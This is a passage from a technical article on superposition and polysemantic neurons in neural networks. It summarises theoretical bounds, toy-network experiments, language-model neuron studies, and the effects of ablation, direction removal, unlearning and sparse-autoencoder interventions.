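Their argument relies on counting bits. Consider a network design that can compute any list of M "and"s, in any order, by changing only its weights. Each of the M! orders requires different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(M!) bits, or roughly M log₂ M. A fixed number of m × m weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds a number of bits proportional to m², so m² must be at least on the order of M log M. The number of weights thus limits how many features a layer can compute, just as it limits how many associations a weight matrix can recall.

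The table compares a width that is enough to store M features, two of them active at a time, with the minimum width needed to compute them using one matrix with eight bits per weight. The gap between the two widths is small at first but becomes very large.

| New features | Enough neurons to store them | Minimum neurons to compute them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | about 900 | about 1,500 |
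| 1 trillion | about 1,800 | about 2.2 million |

Adler and Shavit construct a network that comes close to the minimum, using a fixed number of layers and a number of neurons proportional to √M·log M.

A network that computes one fixed set of features can be much smaller. Hänni and colleagues' network needs a width of only about √N, apart from logarithmic factors, to compute all N(N − 1)/2 pairwise "and"s of N features. This doesn't contradict the minimum, because the network always computes every pair, so its weights don't have to specify which ones to compute. But for a version in which each input feature has its own neuron, Shi and colleagues calculate that the logarithmic factors come to about 25 billion for a million features. The formula therefore describes how the width grows, but doesn't give a realistic size.

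#### What counts as success

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact constants for a simpler arrangement. A shared layer stores N yes/no features along random directions, and k randomly chosen features are active. Each pair of features has its own neuron in the next layer, which adds the two features' readings and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Without interference, the total is 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is. Only neurons in the shared layer count towards the number required.

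The obvious threshold is 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2. It leaves a margin of 1.5 for pairs with no active feature, but only ½ for pairs with one or two. When k is much smaller than N, far more pairs have one active feature than two, so the largest interference is greater among the pairs with one, and they determine the required width. Moving the threshold close to 2 almost doubles the margin for these pairs. The required width is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so it falls to about a quarter.

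The width needed also depends on the definition of success. One criterion is that the average number of wrong answers per trial approaches zero, where each trial uses a new set of directions and active features. The other is that the chance of any wrong answer in a trial approaches zero. The first can require twice the width, because wrong answers come in groups. If one inactive feature has a very high reading, its pairs with many of the active features can fail in the same trial. A few trials with many errors can keep the average high even if almost every trial has none.

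| Threshold | Criterion | Width when k is very small compared with N | Width for k = 10, N = 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | Average number of errors near zero | 16k log N | about 1,840 |
| 1.5 | Almost never any error | 8k log N | about 1,660 |
| Optimised | Average number of errors near zero | 4k log N | about 1,230 |
| Optimised | Almost never any error | 2k log N | about 1,150 |

The eightfold range in the third column applies in the limit where log k is negligible compared with log N. For 10 active features out of 10,000, Li and colleagues' fuller formulas give the widths in the last column, where the largest is only 1.6 times the smallest. The difference shrinks further as a larger share of the features becomes active.

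## What has been found in trained networks

A network can be built by hand so that one neuron helps store several patterns, but training may not produce the same weights. The clearest evidence from trained networks comes from small ones with a known task, because researchers can compare what the network computes with what it was trained to compute. The evidence from language models is less direct because nobody has a complete list of their features.

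### An advantage that came from the task

In one much-studied task, a network with only 50 ReLU neurons has to output ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 features xᵢ. Each feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a value between −1 and 1.

A neuron that handles a single feature can do this perfectly, but there are only enough neurons for half of the features. If the network ignores a feature by always outputting zero, the squared error averages 1/6 when that feature is active, because it is zero for negative values and averages 1/3 for positive ones. A network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50 therefore has an average error of 1/12, or about 0.083. A lower error would suggest that the network is computing more functions than it has neurons.

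In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a network that beat this baseline, and they called the phenomenon compressed computation. But they already suspected that their network relied less on sparse inputs than a network with shared neurons should.

The explanation lay in how they had set up the task. Their network represented each feature as a fixed random direction in 1,000 dimensions. It added the neurons' output to a copy of its input and read the answers from the sum along the same random directions. The correct answer was x + ReLU(x), so the copy was meant to supply the x and the neurons the ReLU(x). But random directions overlap slightly, so the copy also added a little of the other features to each answer.

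The neurons have to correct these errors too. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed that the network is equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons with the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M contains the overlaps between different features with their signs reversed. The extra term Mx is linear, and it mixes other features into each answer.

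When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing term by setting M to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with the term lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. When they replaced M with random matrices, the error fell as the typical entry grew to about 0.03, then rose again with larger entries.

Shi and colleagues could not fully explain how the mixing term, M, helps. The trained neurons read and write mostly within 50 dimensions that M determines, and weights calculated from M alone also beat the baseline, though by less than trained weights do. The baseline of 0.083 is exact only when M is zero, so comparisons with it are less reliable in other cases. Shi and colleagues also note that the published curves come from single runs, with no error bars. The result without M is the most informative, because the baseline is exact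 there and the network fails to beat it.

### Sharing neurons under a different loss

A small change to the training did produce shared computation. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the copy of the input, which sets M to zero. They then changed the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, from the usual squared error to the fourth power of the error. With squared error, the network still handled half of the 100 features and dropped the rest, but with the fourth power it handled all 100 about equally well. Heimersheim also co-wrote both earlier papers.

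Raising errors to a higher power penalises large errors more heavily. For example, a network might either get one feature completely wrong, with an error of 1, or get two features partly wrong, with errors of 0.8 each. Under squared error, the loss is 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second, so dropping a feature gives the lower loss. With the fourth power, the second option's loss falls to 0.82 while the first stays at 1, so sharing is better.

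One measure of how evenly a network spreads its errors is the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean. This ratio is exactly 1 if half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error. Training with squared error gave a ratio of 0.999, while training with the error raised to the power 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8 gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046. The ratio barely changed when training was repeated from different random starting weights.

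#### How the network works

Each feature has large positive input weights, averaging 0.34, to between five and seven neurons, and slightly negative input weights, averaging −0.02, to all the others. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the neurons with large weights the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords.

When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword fire, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. When the feature is negative, the neurons in its codeword don't fire and the others barely respond, so the output stays close to the correct value of zero.

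There are more than two million ways to choose five neurons out of 50, so the network has plenty of possible codewords. Keeping their overlaps small is harder. With about 11 features per neuron, two codewords share an average of 0.55 neurons, so at least 45% of pairs share none.

The researchers tested whether the codewords identify the features. They took the activity that one feature produces in its own codeword and placed it on the neurons of a second feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the network's largest output was for the second feature. The output therefore depends on which neurons are active, and hardly at all on how strongly each one is active.

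The output weights are almost a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. Even a pseudoinverse can't remove all the interference, because 100 features can't have linearly independent directions in 50 neurons. The network limits this interference by underestimating every feature, so a feature at strength 1 comes out at about 0.81. This makes the few active outputs slightly too low but weakens the false signals in the many inactive ones.

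#### How much the choice of neurons matters

Three numbers describe most of this network once the codewords are known: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. Replacing the trained weights with these numbers raised the loss by only 13%. By comparison, a network that handles half the features and ignores the rest has a loss 28 times that of the trained network.

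The researchers then applied the same three-number recipe to codewords they constructed themselves. Some were random, and others were balanced, with every codeword the same length and every neuron in the same number of codewords. They also tried rearranging both kinds to reduce the overlaps between codewords.

| Codewords | Loss compared with the trained network |
| --- | --- |
| From the trained network | 1.13 |
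| Balanced, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Balanced | 1.67 |
| Random | 1.90 |

It therefore matters very little which neurons training assigns to each feature, as long as the codewords overlap only slightly and are spread evenly across the neurons. The trained network still does better than any of these designs, partly because its weights vary. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation, and the rest is unexplained.

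#### What the loss decides

These codes loosely resemble the random subsets of neurons in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, but the trained network has one layer, works with continuous values and has nothing like their error-correction layers. In a network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, the errors were also spread evenly, but the researchers didn't look for codewords there.

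It is also unclear how far the result carries over to other losses. Squared error is enough to make a network share dimensions when it only has to store features, as in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, but in this task it led the network to drop half its features. Language models are trained on a different loss, based on the probability they give to the correct next word, so neither result shows which solution they reach.

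### Codes in other small networks

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), Gibson found similar codes in a network with a different task. This network only has to identify which few inputs are active, whatever their strengths. A Bloom filter records a set of items in a row of on/off cells. Each item switches on several cells, and an item counts as present if all its cells are on. The filter never misses a recorded item, but it wrongly counts an absent item as present if other items have switched on all of its cells. The trained network seems to work in much the same way, with neurons as the cells. Gibson does not have a complete explanation of the trained weights, and warns that results from such a small network are not direct evidence about larger ones.

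The codes that Adler and colleagues found in networks trained on logical formulas are visible in the signs of the weights, so the researchers didn't need to record any activity. Adler and Shavit had already designed a network with such codes by hand, and the researchers wanted to find out whether training ever produces similar ones. The codes emerged gradually from random starting weights.

Trained networks contained codes for several kinds of formula, including some with negated inputs. One surprising case was a formula of the form "(A or B) and (C or D)". It is false exactly when A and B are both false or C and D are both false, so a network can evaluate it by checking for those two combinations. The trained network used this kind of rearrangement, and its codes resembled those for an "or" of several "and"s.

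Most of these networks had only one hidden layer. For deeper ones, Adler and colleagues propose treating each weight matrix as the product of two others. The first would turn the previous layer's codes into one number per feature, and the second would spread those numbers over the codes that the next layer uses. So far they have only preliminary results.

Training doesn't always produce sparse codes. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) studied networks with a limited number of neurons that had to compute the "and" of every pair of inputs. Hänni and colleagues designed their random subsets for this task, but the trained networks had dense circuits.

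### Word pairs in language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) gave an early example from language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They studied seven models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The phrase "social security" is two tokens, but it means something quite different from either word alone. The model therefore has to recognise the combination, and there are far more such combinations than neurons in a layer.

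The researchers chose 21 phrases of this kind. For each one, they collected short texts that ended with the phrase and others that ended with only one of its words in the right position. They then looked for neurons whose activations distinguished the two groups, and found many in the early layers that did so almost perfectly.

On a wider range of text, though, the same neurons fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" and also to "International Coven", a fragment of a longer name. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest responses were to German words beginning with "Schönhe". Those 20 examples show almost none of the other phrases the neuron responds to.

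Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security" but had different sets of other phrases. The sum of their activity was much more specific than any one neuron, and separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. The network that recognised athletes similarly required three neurons to be active together. Such a code suits word pairs because only one pair can end at any given token, so the network never has to represent two at once.

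This evidence does not prove that the networks have more features than neurons. The neurons could also respond to many phrases because the feature directions are rotated relative to the neuron axes. Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons identified the phrases better than random directions did, so the neuron axes do seem to matter. But they did not count the features, and argue only that it is plausible that there are more features than neurons. For example, they argue that GPT-3 has five million neurons and probably has information about more people than that.

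Second, the researchers chose the three neurons and added them up themselves, so the result doesn't show that later layers do the same. The weights provide some indirect support. In a simplified model of this kind of code, neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

Their best-known ablation results concern neurons in the middle layers that seem to respond to a single property of the whole text, such as being in French or in the programming language Go. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. The loss on text in other languages barely changed. These figures suggest that some neurons mostly represent one feature, but they do not show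 the effect of switching off a neuron that many phrases share.

### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

A neuron may respond to unrelated things because the network has too few neurons, or because orthogonal feature directions are not aligned with the neuron axes.

Sometimes the computation itself calls for such a rotation. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

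With x = 3 and y = 2, this gives (25 − 1)/4 = 6. Some neurons would then respond to x + y and others to x − y. A researcher who varied one number at a time would find that each neuron responds to both numbers, even though there are only two quantities to represent. In other cases, the inputs may share a property that the researcher doesn't recognise. For instance, a neuron that tracked entropy would respond both when a gas warms up and when two gases mix, which could look like a coincidence to someone who hadn't studied thermodynamics.

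#### Accidents of training

Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. Shi and colleagues note that this happens even in models with more neurons than they need. A neuron's random starting weights may suit two unrelated features, and training can then strengthen its response to both.

When two sparse features happen to share a neuron, few training examples push the network to separate them. The features rarely occur together, so a later layer that can tell them apart when they occur separately will rarely make a mistake.

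#### Words with several meanings

A neuron that fires for "bank" in both "river bank" and "savings bank" may look polysemantic when it is only responding to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how common this is. They used 407 words with at least two clearly different meanings, in sentences where people had labelled the meaning of each word. They compared neuron activity in nine language models, with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, for four kinds of sentence pair.

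| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same word | most similar activity | second |
| Different word | third | least similar activity |

In every model, two uses of the same word with different meanings produced more similar activity than two synonyms did. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms. In GPT-2, the gap, as a share of the difference between the most and least similar pairs, shrank from 74% to 29% as the text passed through the layers. This fits the idea that the model determines the meaning gradually.

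Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the neurons don't simply inherit this effect from the word embeddings, but their evidence is weak. By their own criterion, the effect should be relatively larger in the neurons than in the embeddings. The gap in the embeddings was 71% to 88% of the full difference, which is more than in most layers of GPT-2. However, a neuron that responds to a word is responding to one feature, whether or not the response comes from the embedding.

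How often shared words cause a neuron to be flagged as polysemantic depends on the measure. Among neurons that a standard score had flagged, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated them shared a word. However, all of these inputs contained words with several meanings, so the figure does not apply to text in general. Correcting the scores for GPT-2 removed the polysemantic label from only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons. Shared words also can't explain the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars, or the one in Pythia that responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven".

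Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. These models rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to a single feature. In the autoencoders that Ait Hou and Hwa examined, between 18% and 36% of the latents active for these words responded alike to both meanings. Making the dictionary four times larger hardly changed this share. One latent responded alike to both meanings of 232 of the words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on almost half of all inputs. Its automatically generated label was "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale".

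#### Descriptions that fit almost anything

The description of a neuron may also be wrong. Researchers often describe a neuron by the theme shared by the inputs that activate it most strongly. As Shi and colleagues recount, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found such themes about as often for random directions as for the neurons of a trained model. Finding one or two clear themes is therefore weak evidence that the network represents that many features there.

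This seems to conflict with the finding that neurons identified word pairs better than random directions did. One likely reason is that the two studies used "neuron" for different things. According to Gurnee and colleagues, the earlier study looked at entries in the running vector to which the layers add their outputs, where there is no reason to expect features to line up with the axes. Gurnee and colleagues studied the outputs of individual neurons, where there is a reason to expect this. They also tested how well each neuron predicted a specific phrase, which is a stricter test than finding a theme.

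Several of these causes can act on the same neuron. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. Counting polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't show how much superposition there is.

### Readable features and used features

A network may not use a feature even if a researcher can read it from a layer. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a result by Hänni and colleagues about layers with random weights. Four neurons without biases are enough to show the idea. Each neuron has a different combination of signs for its weights from two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂.

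| x₁ | x₂ | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, −1) | Weights (−1, 1) | Weights (−1, −1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the activity of the first and last neurons, subtracting that of the middle two, and dividing by 2 gives 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, which is "x₁ and x₂".

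For every pair of inputs, a wide layer with random weights contains many neurons with each combination of signs for the two weights. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over m neurons reduces it roughly in proportion to 1/√m. A probe could therefore read the "and" of any two inputs from this layer, even though the layer is untrained and no later layer uses the result. If a probe finds an "and" in a trained network, the network may have learned to compute it, or random weights may have been enough to provide it.

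To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes accordingly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this when they moved activity from one codeword to another. Gurnee and colleagues switched off individual neurons whose activity indicated a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, and had the model classify people by the same properties. This had very little effect on its answers. The model may have computed the answer in an earlier layer, so that these neurons only reflected it, or other neurons may have carried the same information.

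## What ablation removes

*Ablation* replaces a neuron's activity with a fixed value, usually zero or the neuron's average. Researchers use it to find out whether a network uses the neuron, by measuring how the output changes. People can also use ablation to try to delete a piece of knowledge, but when patterns share neurons, it may leave much of the target pattern in place and disturb unrelated patterns.

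### Zero or average

In the running example, neurons 1 and 2 have activity (1, 1) for pattern a and (1, −1) for pattern b. The readouts are (½, ½) for a and (½, −½) for b.

Suppose a is present at strength 1, b is absent, and someone sets neuron 1 to zero. The activity becomes (0, 1). The reading for a falls from 1 to ½, so the ablation removes only half of the target pattern. The reading for b falls from 0 to −½ because neuron 1 no longer contributes the +½ that canceled neuron 2's −½.

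If a has strength s and b has strength t, neuron 1 has activity s + t and neuron 2 has activity s − t. Without neuron 1, the reading for a is (s − t)/2 and the reading for b is (t − s)/2. Ablating neuron 1 therefore removes the sum of the two strengths and leaves their difference, rather than removing just a or just b.

Replacing a neuron's activity with its average can have a very different effect. Suppose the network receives only a or b, at strength 1 and equally often. Neuron 1's activity is then always 1, so replacing it with its average changes nothing. Neuron 2's activity is 1 for a and −1 for b, so its average is 0. Replacing it with that average gives (1, 0) for both patterns, so every later layer responds identically to a and b.

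| Ablation | Readings for a and b when a is present | Readings for a and b when b is present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | ½, −½ | −½, ½ |
| Neuron 1 set to its average, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Neuron 2 set to zero, which is also its average | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Both readouts give the two neurons weights of the same size, but on these inputs neuron 2 carries all the information about which pattern is present. Setting neuron 1 to zero makes every reading wrong, though the signs of the readings still identify the pattern.

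Zero is a particularly poor substitute for the value of a neuron that is normally active. If both neurons rest at 10 and the reading neuron has a bias of −10, as in an earlier version of the example, pattern a gives (11, 11) and a reading of 1. Setting neuron 1 to zero changes the reading to 5.5 − 10 = −4.5. Of that 5.5 drop, 5 comes from removing the resting level, which carries no information about a.

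Replacing a neuron's activity with its average avoids this problem, but the average depends on the inputs used to calculate it. If the neurons again rest at zero, and a third kind of input, containing neither pattern, is as common as the other two, neuron 1 averages ⅔. Replacing its activity with ⅔ on an input with neither pattern gives the activity (⅔, 0). Both readings are then ⅓ instead of 0, so the ablation has added a trace of each pattern.

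### Patterns spread over many neurons

A pattern spread evenly over n neurons has entries of +1/√n or −1/√n. If we read it with the same vector, each neuron contributes 1/n, so setting q neurons to zero lowers the reading from 1 to 1 − q/n.

A second pattern of this kind, orthogonal to the first, reads zero because n products cancel. Removing q of the products leaves a remainder. For a random choice of neurons in a wide layer, its typical size is √(q(1 − q/n))/n. With n = 1,000 this gives:

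| Neurons set to zero | Reading for the target | Typical false reading for another pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The false readings are much smaller than in the two-neuron example. But whenever the second pattern, or any other pattern of this kind, is present, its own reading also falls to 1 − q/n. Choosing different neurons to switch off doesn't prevent this, because every pattern uses every neuron equally. Even with half the layer switched off, a later neuron with a bias of −0.2 would still respond to the target, and stopping that response would require switching off nearly the whole layer.

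Neuron ablation can be more selective when the code is sparse. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network to share 50 neurons among 100 features. Switching off the few neurons in one feature's codeword should remove most or all of that feature's response, but only about a tenth of another feature's neurons on average. Selectivity therefore depends heavily on the code, which is usually unknown in a language model.

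### Switching off neurons in language models

Some early work on language models assumed a favourable case. In 2022, Dai and colleagues popularised the term "knowledge neurons" for neurons they linked to the expression of particular facts and found mostly in the last layers. Later results give reasons to doubt that switching off whole neurons is a good way to remove anything. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compares gentler methods with full masking, which sets the chosen neurons to zero on every input. It lists Dai's study among the sources of full masking.

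The experiments used Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek-R1, with texts or words from five sets of labelled categories. A neuron here means one entry in the vector that a layer passes on. For each category, the 80 neurons with the highest average activity were listed. When the categories were four parts of speech, about 38% of the neurons on at least one of Gemma's lists were on all four. Switching off the neurons listed for nouns would therefore also switch off many of those most active for verbs.

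Three of the four gentler methods take an entry's current value into account. One of them, the researchers' own, estimates the probability p that a value came from the target category and multiplies the value by 1 − p. If the target category is sports news, and a value of 6 is three times as likely to have come from sports news as from all the other categories combined, then p is ¾ and the value falls to 1.5. Values far from the target category's usual range stay as they are.

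Fereidouni and colleagues measured selectivity by subtracting the average loss of accuracy on the other categories from the loss on the target category. They also recorded the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The table shows Gemma's results for four categories of news. The last two rows show the results of applying the same methods to the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

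| What was changed | Method | Selectivity, in percentage points | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entries | Full masking | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| Entries | Scaling by 1 − p | 34.7 | 0.4 |
| Latents | Full masking | 60.2 | 4.8 |
| Latents | Scaling by 1 − p | 60.1 | 0.2 |

Full masking of latents looks just as selective here when measured by accuracy, but when measured by the model's confidence in its answers, it scored almost zero, while scaling scored 0.44. Across all the autoencoders and categories tested on Gemma, full masking was the worst method on 36 of 40 selectivity measures. Changing latents instead of entries improved scaling in 38 of 40 comparisons, but improved full masking, a cruder intervention, in only 19.

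Full masking sometimes did best on the original entries. With 14 categories of encyclopedia article, it had the best selectivity of any method, at 16.9 points, but it raised perplexity by 10.9, while scaling raised it by less than 0.1. Scaling needs labelled examples of every category, including the ones to be preserved, and someone who wants to remove one fact from a model has no complete list of what else it contains.

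#### Neurons chosen for forgetting

The method in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, September 2026) has the same difficulty with shared neurons. It selects the 5% of entries in each of the last four blocks that vary most across the texts a model should forget. To check whether these entries are specific to those texts, Prenkaj and colleagues repeated the selection with texts the model should retain. They used 40 examples of each kind, about made-up authors.

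In Llama 3.1, 27% of the entries selected for forgetting were also selected for retention, compared with 38% in a DeepSeek model, 46% in Phi 3 and 59% in Qwen 2.5. The shared entries were a majority in Qwen, although Prenkaj and colleagues describe them as a minority. Two independent selections of 5% would share only about 5% of their entries, so the overlap was between five and twelve times what chance would give. However, part of the overlap may come from entries that vary a lot on any text.

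Variance is also an imperfect guide to the information an entry carries. It worked in the running example, where neuron 1 had no variance and replacing it by its average changed nothing. But an entry that equals 5 on every text to be forgotten and 0 on all other text would identify the material perfectly, and a search for variance within that material would miss it.

Prenkaj and colleagues handle the shared entries by adding small networks that read the current activity and decide how far to suppress each selected entry. On the made-up authors, the selected entries kept between 1% and 6% of their value on average for material to forget, and about 80% for material to retain. Choosing the same number of entries at random left the models close to their original behaviour. In a test on real people, gating only the top 1% of entries instead of the top 10% made both forgetting and general performance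 worse, because the added networks suppressed those entries more strongly.

Adversarial questions recovered little of the knowledge, so the paper concludes that it is gone and not just harder to reach. But the method leaves every weight of the original model unchanged, so anyone who can detach the added networks gets the original model back.

Image generators also have weights that several concepts share. In *Forget-It-All*, Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026) identified the weights that respond to each of several objects or artistic styles. Removing every weight that responded to any of these concepts severely damaged the images, because some of the weights responded to most or all of them. The researchers therefore kept the widely shared weights and removed the more specific ones.

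#### Masking and amplifying

Ablation can also understate what a neuron is able to do. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) studied two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2. They grouped sparse-autoencoder latents by meaning and counted how many groups each neuron was strongly connected to. They then masked or amplified neurons and measured how far next-word predictions moved towards the meanings of the connected groups.

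Neurons with more connections generally had larger effects, except for a few with more than 500 connections. Masking these few had less effect than masking neurons with fewer connections, but amplifying them had a far greater effect. Gong and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason, based on the formula for spread-out patterns, is that masking a neuron removes at most the small share it contributes to each pattern, while amplifying it can add any amount.

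### Removing a direction

If a feature lies along a direction, it seems better to remove the direction than any of the neurons. For a direction v of length 1, the new activity is

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The activity (8, −2) contains pattern a at strength 3 and pattern b at strength 5. Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 subtracts (3, 3) and leaves (5, −5). The reading for a is now 0 and the reading for b is still 5, so this deletes a without changing b, which switching off neuron 1 did not do.

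Ablation can remove one pattern and leave the other intact because a and b are orthogonal. If another feature's direction w has length 1 and overlaps the ablated direction v by c, removing v turns w into w − cv. The reading along w falls from 1 to 1 − c², so an overlap of 0.1 reduces the feature's strength by 1% and an overlap of 0.5 reduces it by 25%.

Elhage and colleagues found five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions. Removing one feature's direction leaves the two neighbouring features at 0.90 of their strength and the other two at 0.35. The remaining activity lies on a single line, so one number has to represent all four remaining features.

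Removing one feature's direction weakens each of the others less in a wider layer. With 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, each remaining feature loses a thousandth of its strength on average. Across all 9,999, the losses add up to the strength of ten features. Removing 100 directions weakens each remaining feature by about a tenth. Switching off 100 of the 1,000 neurons does about the same damage to patterns spread over the whole layer, but removing the directions also erases the 100 targeted features.

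Ablation removes a feature completely only if the feature's direction is known exactly. If the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true one, removing it leaves 19% of the feature's strength along the true direction. The leftover vector is 44% as long as the original, and a readout pointed along it could still detect the feature.

#### Do overlapping directions affect each other in practice?

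Gong and colleagues tested the effect of overlap by adding activity along a direction instead of removing it. If the directions of two features overlap by c, adding α along the first should raise the reading of the second by αc. They selected 180 target latents in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2. For each target, they chose other latents with unrelated descriptions whose directions overlapped the target's to different degrees. They added activity along those directions and measured whether the predicted words moved towards the target's meaning.

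The predictions moved towards the target, and they moved further when the overlap was larger. This effect remained when the researchers controlled for how similar the descriptions were, but it was much weaker in GPT-2 than in Pythia.

The experiment's design makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers tried a range of strengths on every test sentence and recorded the best result. The latents with large overlaps were also uncommon, since 85.5% of overlaps in one layer of Pythia were below 0.1.

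The pairs may also have been related. The researchers gave a language model two pairs with equally dissimilar descriptions, one with high overlap and one with low, and asked which was more closely related. It chose the high-overlap pair 64% of the time, so some of the overlap may reflect real associations that the descriptions miss. When the researchers replaced the latents' directions with ones computed from the gradients of individual words, the effects were about ten times larger but hardly depended on the overlap, so the simple formula doesn't cover every case.

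### Switching off a latent

A sparse autoencoder allows a more selective operation. It writes a layer's activity as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ is the activity of the corresponding latent, b is a constant vector and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Switching off latent i subtracts fᵢvᵢ and leaves the rest, including ε, in place.

Switching off a latent differs from removing the direction vᵢ. Suppose two features overlap by 0.3 and only the second is active, at strength 1. Removing the first feature's direction subtracts 0.3v₁, all of which came from the second feature. If the autoencoder correctly sets f₁ = 0, switching off the first feature's latent changes nothing. The autoencoder is nonlinear, so it can filter out the interference before the activity is edited. But its mistakes become part of the edit, and any part of the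 target in ε remains.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, compared latents with neurons in Pythia-70M. The model had to choose the right form of a verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like" followed by "does" or "do". They estimated how much each latent or neuron affected the choice, kept the most important ones and replaced the rest with their averages. Fewer than 100 components from the autoencoder-based breakdown accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

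The first figure overstates the autoencoders' advantage because some of the components it counts are error vectors ε, each of which can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing components instead of keeping them showed a similar contrast. Ablating a few components from the breakdown eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with all the error vectors left in place, while it took hundreds of neurons to do the same.

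#### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues then used latents to correct a classifier that was meant to identify professors and nurses from short biographies but had learned to recognise gender instead. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so recognising gender was enough to classify every example correctly. The researchers tested it on balanced data, in which gender does not predict profession.

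The SHIFT method starts by estimating which latents affect the classifier's answer most. Ablating them one at a time would be slow, so SHIFT uses gradients to approximate the effect of setting each latent to zero. A person then examines the important latents and switches off those unrelated to profession. An optional last step retrains the classifier on the edited activity.

In the table, "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The gender column gives the accuracy when the classifier's answers are scored as guesses about gender, so 50% is ideal.

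| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Ablating neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Neuron ablation had an advantage over SHIFT in this comparison. According to *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), the procedure uses balanced data to find the neurons most responsible for predicting gender, then tries ablating different numbers of them, from 1 to 200. SHIFT chooses its latents without balanced data. But 200 neurons may have been too few, since the verb task took hundreds.

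The result also depends on how the latents are chosen. Automatic selection with balanced data matched SHIFT's overall accuracy but reached only 62.9% for the worst group. A person can recognise a latent for "she" or "her" without balanced data, but may not know what to do with one whose meaning is unclear. The autoencoders also left between 1% and 15% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained, and no one can inspect that part for traces of gender in the same way.

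Later work suggests that the method isn't limited to one set of autoencoders or one small model. *Decoding Dark Matter* raised worst-group accuracy by a further 12.5% with autoencoders specialised for the subject. Some of these autoencoders' latents captured activity that had previously counted as error. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested SHIFT and a faster method of choosing latents on three language models. The faster method used fewer latents and did about as well or better.

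These experiments measure whether a classifier stops using gender. The language model's weights do not change, so gender can still be read from its activity before the edit.

### Interventions through an unused path

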